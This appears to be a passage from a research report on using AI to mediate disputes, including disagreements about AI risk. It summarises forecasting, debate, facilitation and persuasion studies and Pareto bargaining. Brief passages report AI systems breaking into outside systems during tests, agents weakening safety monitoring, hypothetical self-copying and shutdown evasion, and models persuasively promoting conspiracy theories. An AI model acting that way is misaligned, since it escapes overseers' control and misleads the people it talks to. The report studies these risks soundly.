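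Some answers would increase disagreement. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. If they didn't, the concerned group would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues expected this question to increase disagreement by about 10% for a typical pair.

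For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would give most weight to superforecasters, and the concerned group to alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than simply follow their peers. But evidence that convinces one camp's experts may therefore do little to persuade the other camp. A moderator who wanted to settle the dispute would need to find a source that both trusted.

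All these numbers are fragile. One question asked for the risk of catastrophe if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The median forecast among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. In the version that participants spent an hour on, it was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Such disasters might raise the forecast by showing that AI is dangerous, or lower it by frightening governments into acting in time.

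### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two sides had failed to understand each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and people's accounts of their opponents' case closely matched what the opponents had written. Both groups understood, for example, that sceptics think it would be very hard to kill everyone, and that the concerned group thinks competition makes AI companies careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, since people can list an argument without having thought it through, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

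The result also counts against Critch's claim to Filan that talking longer can always uncover a confusion or a difference in information. These participants talked for weeks and found many differences, but this did not lead them to agree.

The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but no single near-term question accounted for more than about 5–10% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, so a combination of events could matter more than these figures suggest.

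Expectations about the more distant future explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that robots would lag behind software, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

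The groups' forecasts were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These included extinction, AI halving the population, and AI lowering people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median forecast for when the first such outcome would occur. Medians need not add up to 100%.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
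|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not before 3023 | 70% | 60% |

This is common ground, but of limited use to people deciding whether to release a system next month. Some sceptics' comments may be more useful. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The median forecasts for a disaster of that size by 2100 were 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. Direction 24 relies on the possibility that people this far apart on the facts might still agree on precautions.

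Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed differences in outlook that go well beyond AI. Sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments and expect the world to change slowly. The concerned group points out that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and doubts that past rates of change are much guide to anything as new as smarter-than-human AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which draws on an interview with Ezra Karger, adds that sceptics think the world is more resilient to catastrophe.

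A concerned participant called Teshi described how these habits of thought produce such different numbers. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. The concerned group does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has four items, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 6% risk of extinction and the other gives 94%. Neither calculation contains an error that a moderator could point out. The two sides would have to agree on which list describes the world, and in effect they have different priors about that.

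### The forecasts since 2023

AI has progressed faster than either group in the original tournament expected. Superforecasters predicted that an AI system would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, but that doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

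Participants in the project also forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. This should hardly change the sceptics' view of the risk, since in 2023 their median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not.

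Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour were expected to matter more. One question asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy their own expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking or evading their controls. Some incidents of 2026 resemble these behaviours. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI described agents that weakened its safety monitoring. These incidents alone do not settle the question, because a "yes" also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. Even a "yes" would have left the median sceptic's risk estimate at only 0.20%, compared with 0.12% for a "no".

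None of this shows how far the sceptics have moved. People are not always good at predicting what will change their minds. The concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered them because policymakers had started to pay attention. Sceptics may likewise find a real break-in more worrying than a hypothetical one. One of the project's questions is whether the tournament's median superforecaster will put the risk at 5% or more when surveyed again in 2030.

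The two sides may also dispute whether a demonstration counts. A sceptic called James objected that models might meet METR's conditions "only barely". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong argued that one condition would be much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware, because humans would need a team of engineers to meet it. A moderator should settle such details before the evidence arrives, while neither side knows which interpretation will favour it.

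A newer panel disagreed about which AI risks were most concerning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, followed by the centralisation of power on 23.5%. The question differs from FRI's, so the results can't show whether the gap over extinction has narrowed. They suggest that a committee overseeing AI could agree that the risks are serious and still disagree about which to tackle first.

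### Who changes their mind at a public event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%.

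| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from only two people, so the safer conclusion is that people who know the arguments well seldom change their estimates. This fits FRI's experience. Before the event, estimates did not vary significantly with familiarity, but afterwards less familiar people tended to give higher estimates.

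The study is better evidence of persuasion than of learning. The audience had chosen to attend, Soares was both the main speaker and an author of the study, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Newcomers' confidence also rose more than anyone else's after about an hour. A speaker with the opposite view might have moved them just as far in the other direction. Critch and Krueger's warnings about manipulation apply here because a mediator would have much more influence over newcomers to AI oversight than over specialists.

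### An AI-assisted dispute that an experiment could settle

Philip Tetlock, who worked on the FRI project, later took part in an adversarial collaboration that used AI. It concerned minority salience, the tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture of many faces. Two camps of scientists disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the minority in the picture is also a minority in their own community.

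*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in June 2026, describes using language models to extract each camp's claims, organise them and identify the central disagreements. The models also wrote first drafts of experiments to test the claims. The scientists refined these into two experiments and registered their plans in advance, so that nobody could change the test after seeing the results. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities.

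People exaggerated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged, which is a better outcome than many adversarial collaborations achieve. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in such a collaboration said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

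Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with the same collaboration without AI, so the models' contribution is unknown. The two camps converged after seeing new data from experiments that people could have designed themselves. But much like the workshop organiser in ARCHES, the models helped the two sides work out where to look for the answer.

This is harder for AI risk, because nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. Smaller questions can be tested, such as whether a given model will resist shutdown under agreed conditions. Language models could plausibly help with these by proposing many more cruxes than FRI's 250 and by catching ambiguous wording early. But better wording would not remove the main obstacle for Blake and Yael, who interpreted the same result differently.

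None of these projects used an AI to mediate between people who disagree about AI risk. In an "anti-debate" that Boeree shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball argued about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view, criticise his own and look for a synthesis. An AI mediator could run a similar exercise, but Boeree's post describes an experimental format and does not measure whether anyone's views changed.

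CONSIDER is a closer AI tool, a prototype for helping people navigate radical moral disagreements. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes some of its risks. A system that never concedes a point may encourage users to try to win, while one that concedes too readily will not challenge them. Users may also let the system form their opinions for them, especially when it summarises their position.

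Using AI to summarise a dispute about AI risk raises a further problem, because the system writing the summary is an example of the technology in dispute. Several of FRI's concerned participants thought that an advanced AI system might well develop dangerous goals, so they would have reason to distrust such a system's account of their case. Sceptics might equally distrust a model that a safety-minded company had trained to emphasise danger. The two sides could check the summaries themselves, as FRI's participants did on their calls, but they would then be doing much of the mediator's work.

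## Whether AI help brings people closer to the truth

Nobody can yet say whether Blake or Yael is right about AI risk, so a moderator that brought them closer to agreement might be moving one or both of them away from the truth. To test whether AI help makes people more accurate, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Experiments with such questions show that AI can help, sometimes substantially, but also that the same models can move people about as far towards a falsehood.

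### Two advisers or one

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried this with people who already held strong views. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics whether specific claims about it were true. A person's general outlook does not settle such claims, so someone who rightly thinks masks work may still misjudge a claim that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The study also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

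Participants gave an answer and said how confident they were. They then questioned two copies of GPT-4o for three rounds and answered again. The two copies argued for opposite answers and cited scientific sources. In the comparison sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was chosen to be wrong about half the time. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
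|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate made both mainstream participants and sceptics about seven points more accurate. The single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Mainstream participants were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after the single adviser. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

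Confidence followed a similar pattern. Rahman and colleagues used a score that rises when people become surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one. Debate raised it by about 15 points in both camps. The single adviser lowered it by 13 points among mainstream participants, and its effect on sceptics was unclear. People remained overconfident even after debate. The average squared error of their confidence was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

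Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often that adviser is wrong. Based on the published figures, participants ended up right about 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the true answer, and 37% when it argued for the false one. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead them to the true answer more often than debate would. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, as when one company's model advises a committee that includes its competitors.

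The two camps were about equally accurate from the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether debate can close a gap in accuracy between them. A larger follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about. About half of its 507 participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 50% with a single adviser. The debate group happened to start lower, so it had more room to improve.

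Carro and colleagues also had some participants discuss the question in small groups after reading the debate. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. The most accurate method, at 65.3%, was to combine people's separate answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident members. These results raise doubts about the assumption behind Direction 23 that talking a dispute through is worthwhile, although the discussions lasted only three to ten minutes.

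AI judges had more trouble. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mix of models seems to have protected these panels from the groupthink that ARCHES warned about.

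*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems break a disagreement down into simpler points that a judge can check, instead of trying to win. This is closer to the patient questioning that Critch recommended to Filan.

### Facts that only one member knows

Committee members often already have the information that advisers would supply in a debate, but each member has only part of it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can find the best option only by combining what its members know.

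Suppose that three people must hire either Novak or Reyes, and that the better candidate is the one with more strengths.

| Member | Known strengths of Novak | Known strengths of Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Pat | Experience, references | Languages |
| Quinn | Experience, references | Budgeting |
| Rosa | Experience, references | Teaching |

Each member knows of two strengths for Novak and one for Reyes, so all three prefer Novak. But together they know of three strengths for Reyes, who is the better candidate. If they voted at the outset, they would unanimously choose the weaker candidate, and a mediator whose only goal was agreement would have nothing left to do.

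Discussion may not help much, because any of the three can bring up Novak's experience but only Pat can mention Reyes's languages. If Pat and Quinn share what they know and Rosa stays silent, Pat and Quinn see a 2–2 tie, and only Rosa can tell that Reyes is ahead. Somebody needs to ask Rosa, and a facilitator can do that without knowing anything about the candidates.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave a harder version of the task to 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Each member's facts favoured the same wrong city. GPT-4o facilitated some of the groups. It had none of the facts, but it drew in quiet members and kept a tally of pros and cons. The groups it facilitated mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the facilitated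 groups, compared with 39% of the unaided ones.

The AI-facilitated groups did not choose better. The best city was chosen by 23% of them, 30% of groups with an untrained human facilitator and 31% of groups with no facilitator, and these differences could be due to chance. Members shared too few facts, but that was only part of the problem. In 63% of the AI-facilitated groups, simply counting the facts that members had mentioned would have put the best city ahead. Groups seemed to give more weight to facts about the city everyone had favoured at the start than to facts about the others.

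A newer facilitator had more success. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose among candidates for a university post. GPT-5 followed the conversation and stepped in when it judged help was needed. It could summarise, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another option if the group seemed to agree too soon. It was not told the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 unaided groups (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 groups with the facilitator (56.5%). The result was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

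This facilitator may have done better because it used a stronger model and challenged early agreement. The task may also have been easier, since members started with different favourites and had no shared mistake to overcome. Neither experiment can separate these causes.

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore also have come from winning over a last dissenter in groups that already leaned the right way. This explanation fits the results for groups with private messages, which made more correct decisions without clearly sharing more private facts about the best candidate.

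Everyone in this experiment earned a bonus if the group unanimously chose correctly, so nobody had a reason to hide information. A company with private evidence that its rival's approach is safer would have a reason to hide it, and a friendly prompt to speak up might not be enough to get the company to share that evidence.

### Persuasion that works in both directions

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI system could substantially weaken a person's belief in a conspiracy theory. Many researchers had assumed that evidence does little to move committed believers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why the conversations worked by changing one feature at a time. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts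 or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

The method can work even when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Talking to the AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points, compared with a conversation about something else. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied more on urging caution. The evidence was mixed on whether people were also less drawn to conspiracy theories about later events.

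These results are less encouraging because evidence-based argument from an AI can also strengthen false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version had similar effects. However, very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory.

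Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the decrease almost unchanged at 11.0. In some conversations, the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Belief still rose on average, because true statements can mislead when the speaker leaves out context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

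Newer models responded very differently when told to promote a conspiracy theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted it. A developer can apparently build a model that resists such instructions, but users cannot count on every developer to do so.

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, but it also made the most persuasive models' claims less accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other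 instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16.0% across all set-ups. The false claims probably did not cause the shift in opinion, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The most persuasive set-up may have been less accurate because a model that has to keep producing facts starts to run out of true ones.

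*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models also changed voters' preferences between candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, again mostly with facts and evidence. Models backing right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, reports that political advertising usually changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

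### What separates moderation from persuasion

Persuasion can bring people closer to the truth if whoever instructs the AI already knows the answer. Overseers who disagree about a new AI system do not already know it, so they need a system that will help whichever side turns out to be right.

This suggests a test for telling moderators from persuaders. A moderator works in the same way whichever answer is true, whereas a persuader's operator chooses the conclusion in advance. The facilitator in Córdova and colleagues' experiment passes, since it did not know which candidate was best and was not told to favour one. A debate also passes, because although each debater is a persuader, the two have equal opportunities and the rules do not favour either verdict. An AI that debunks conspiracy theories fails, however accurate it is, because its operator has already decided what it should argue.

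A neutral tone does not stop an AI from changing people's beliefs. In one version of the *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them. Belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as usual, because the AI was still giving facts and arguments against it.

Alsobay and colleagues draw a different distinction, between process and content. A facilitator intervenes in the process by managing participation or summarising the discussion, and contributes content by offering opinions or new information. A facilitator that stays out of the content can still steer the group, though less easily. In the hiring example, it could steer the group towards Novak just by leaving Rosa alone and remarking that everyone seems to agree, without expressing an opinion or saying anything false.

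A system can also be biased without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. With openly available language models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The Habermas Machine also picks the draft that it predicts people will like best, and it does not check facts, so it might favor inaccurate drafts even though its operator has no conclusion in mind.

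### Whether a participant could tell

The evidence suggests that participants usually could not tell when the AI was biased. In the first experiment with GPT-4o, participants rated an AI promoting a conspiracy theory about as unbiased as others rated an AI arguing against one. They also rated its arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI increased more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that it may have seemed more collaborative because it supported ideas that participants already found partly credible. A biased mediator might likewise seem most helpful to the committee members it agreed with.

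Knowing that a message comes from an AI does not seem to make it much less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that political messages written by AI shifted views by 9.7 points on average, and that labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that debunking by an AI worked equally well when the researchers presented it as an expert and implied that it was human.

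Disclosing an AI's aim may not help much either. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without a warning. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out that warnings offer moderate protection.

A warning about bias may do more, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased. But the AI in that experiment was arguing for the consensus view of academic economists and had been told not to fabricate evidence, so suspicion can make people resist sound arguments as well as misleading ones. A committee member who disliked where a discussion was heading could exploit this by accusing an honest mediator of bias.

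Participants' satisfaction is also an unreliable guide to how well an AI facilitator works. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money among charities. They preferred having an AI facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, but it did not significantly increase agreement or make people's shares of the conversation more equal. Córdova and colleagues' participants likewise preferred the facilitator that addressed the whole group, although private messages worked just as well.

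People can recover once someone exposes the deception. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told misled participants what had happened and used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up lower than before the study. But the researchers already knew that the AI had misled people, while a committee would first have to find that out.

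To check the mediator, a group would probably have to look beyond the conversation. Members could read the mediator's instructions, or rerun a discussion with the two sides' positions swapped. In the hiring example, they could swap the candidates' names and see whether the facilitator still prompted Rosa. They could also include questions with known answers, though a capable system might recognise these and behave well only when answering them. Two rival developers could each run these checks themselves, but only if the mediator's operator let them see the instructions and repeat the conversations.

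## Plans that people can accept while still disagreeing

Two AI developers might check a mediator thoroughly, hear all the evidence it can gather, and still disagree about whether a new system is safe. Direction 24 is meant to help people in this position find a plan they can both accept. For this, ARCHES refers to a theorem that Critch and Stuart Russell published in 2017 about how one AI system should serve two principals who expect different things to happen. The plans it describes are attractive to both sides when they sign, but one side may later regret signing.

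### Harsanyi's fixed weights

A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for one principal without being worse for another. If a plan is not Pareto optimal, at least one principal could do better without making the others worse off.

The economist John Harsanyi showed how to find Pareto-optimal plans for people who have the same beliefs. Each principal's utility function assigns every outcome a number for how much that principal values it. The AI system multiplies each principal's utility by a fixed weight, adds the results, and chooses the plan with the highest expected total.

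In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot gives them equal weight, it splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30 + 0. It would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least twice Bob's.

Now suppose that nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour, but both want the robot to give the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right. Each expects to get 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, compared with 20 from half a cake. No fixed weights can produce this plan, because weights that favour Alice when the cake is red also favour her when it is green.

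### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal plan for people with different beliefs has to let the weights change. The system judges what each action would do for a principal by that principal's own beliefs. It also gives more weight to principals who thought that what has happened was likely. After observing $o$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

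$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a]\;+\;w_2\,P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a]$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the starting weights. $P_1(o)$ is the probability the first principal assigned to $o$ in advance, given what the system had done, and $E_1[U_1\mid o,a]$ is the utility this principal expects from action $a$ given $o$. If the principals have the same beliefs, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are always equal, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

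Suppose a cautious company and a bold one share an AI system and start with weights of 0.5 each. The cautious company puts the chance of a serious security incident in the first year at 80%, and the bold company puts it at 20%. If an incident happens, the cautious company's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the bold company's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of four to one. The system will then accept any loss to the bold company of less than four units in order to gain one unit for the cautious company. If no incident happens that year, the ratio is four to one in the bold company's favour. If the companies then split 80% to 20% on a second prediction and the outcome favours the same company again, the ratio rises to 16 to one.

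A change in the weights does not always change what the system does. If Alice had thought the cake was 60% likely to be red and Bob 40%, a red cake would give her only one and a half times his weight, and the robot would still split it.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Critch (2017) interprets the changing weights as a way of settling bets. If there is still a bet that both principals would like the system to settle for them, the plan is not yet Pareto optimal. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) turned the theorem into a framework for AI agents, then built a simple agent and studied its behaviour in a simple environment. ARCHES adopted the theorem for Direction 24 two years later. The Habermas Machine, the best-known AI mediator, instead gives every member an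 equal vote, regardless of how well that member has predicted events.

The theorem does not specify the starting weights. As Critch points out, a plan that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, since any help for the neglected principal would make the favoured one worse off. No government would sign a plan that ignored it, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights, and each will compare the offer with what it could get alone.

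The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise them, so a service like the one Direction 23 describes would have to finish its work before the theorem applied. If Bob has secretly seen the cake, Alice would do better to learn what he saw than to bet against him. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. Unless she offers enough, Bob gains more by keeping quiet and taking the bet.

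### When the loser wants to leave

Alice and Bob both accept the plan because each expects to win. Suppose the colour of the first cake determines how the robot will divide a new cake every week from then on. The first cake is red, so Alice gets every cake and Bob gets none. If Bob could earn 10 a week by himself, he would now be better off leaving.

Critch and Russell write that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, but only if the principals still honour them once it is clear who has won the bets. They left it to later research to model principals who keep some control over the system after its launch, as companies and governments certainly would. A company or government that lost most of its influence could withdraw its engineers and computing power and use what it had learned from the joint project to build a competing system. ARCHES proposed shared control to prevent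 this kind of break-up.

A smaller bet would be more likely to last. If the loser still got half a cake every second week, the loser would average 10 a week and no longer gain by leaving, while the winner would average 25. When they sign, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than the 27 from the full bet but more than the 20 from splitting every cake. For two AI developers, the equivalent would be a minimum weight that neither could lose. That minimum would have to rise if working together made each of them better able to compete alone.

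Betting on safety also gives people a reason to interfere with the evidence. In the two-company example, the bold company loses most of its influence if a security incident comes to light, so it has a motive to hide one. The cautious company has a motive to present a minor fault as a serious incident. They would need an auditor they both trust before they could safely tie control of the system to a security incident.

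Catastrophe itself is a poor subject for a bet because nobody could collect if it happened. Blake, the typical sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.20%, and Yael, his concerned counterpart, put it at 22.9%. If they started with equal weights and the century ended safely, Blake would have about 1.3 times Yael's weight. If the catastrophe happened, Yael would gain influence, but it would be useless to her. Any compensation would have to come beforehand, perhaps as stricter precautions from the start.

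They could bet on a warning sign instead. Yael thought it 31.5% likely that evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, and Blake thought it 15% likely. Such a finding would give Yael about 2.1 times Blake's weight, early enough for her to use it. If the evaluators found nothing, Blake would have about 1.2 times Yael's.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

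Even if everyone kept to such a plan, their agreement might not be a good reason to carry it out. Welfare economists often rely on the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that a shared preference justifies this conclusion only when people also share their reasons. Mongin calls agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity". His argument holds even if everyone is rational. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

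The cake example shows that people can agree on a plan that leaves them with less in total. Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 27 from the bet, or 54 between them. But only one of them will get the cake, so their utilities will add up to 30 whatever colour it is, compared with 40 if they split it. Both still prefer the bet because each expects to get the whole cake.

To look for plans like this, a committee could ask whether any single forecast would make a plan attractive to every member. Alice should prefer the bet to half a cake only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so no single forecast makes the bet attractive to both. Some precautions against AI risk might pass this test, since at least one of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics thought the right policies would be the same under a much higher forecast. People who accept that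 view can support those policies whichever forecast is right.

Spurious unanimity is especially worrying when outsiders share the risk. Two developers might both vote to release a system early because each expects to dominate the market afterwards. They cannot both be right, but a joint committee would not stop the release, because both want to take the risk.

Mongin asked what an impartial observer should conclude from people's preferences, whereas Critch and Russell wanted to make shared ownership attractive enough that rivals would choose it over a race. A bet about future influence could be worth making for that purpose, even if the two sides accept it for incompatible reasons. This defence is much weaker if the bet itself makes an accident more likely.

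### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The best-documented attempt to use AI to find a common position in a serious conflict was made during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, from April to July 2024. At the time, many people doubted that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could find meaningful common ground.

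The organisers divided participants into Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. In the initial phase, which involved about 100 people, each group held its own dialogue. Israeli Jews went first because of the imbalance of power between the sides. Participants listed "red lines", meaning things they would not do themselves or accept from the other side. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had independently ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared such results to build trust before bringing the groups together. Rival AI developers could do the same, with the stronger company stating its own limits first.

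One dispute was about what "justifying" meant. Israeli participants had said that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 was a red line. Reviewers worried that this would also forbid people to explain why it happened. Israeli and Palestinian facilitators agreed that "justifying" the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while "explaining" it meant describing its causes. Critch's example of two people who unknowingly meant different things by "distress" is similar, except that human facilitators found the confusion in this dispute.

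About 120 people then took part in the joint dialogue, in Hebrew, Arabic and English. They wrote anonymous answers to questions and voted on one another's answers, and software estimated the votes they had not cast. To find answers with support across the groups, the organisers mainly scored each answer by its support in the group that liked it least, so a large group could not outvote a small one. For example, an answer would score 60% if 98% of one group, 95% of another and 60% of the third agreed with it. The organisers also used a version of the algorithm behind Community Notes, in case the first method missed good candidates.

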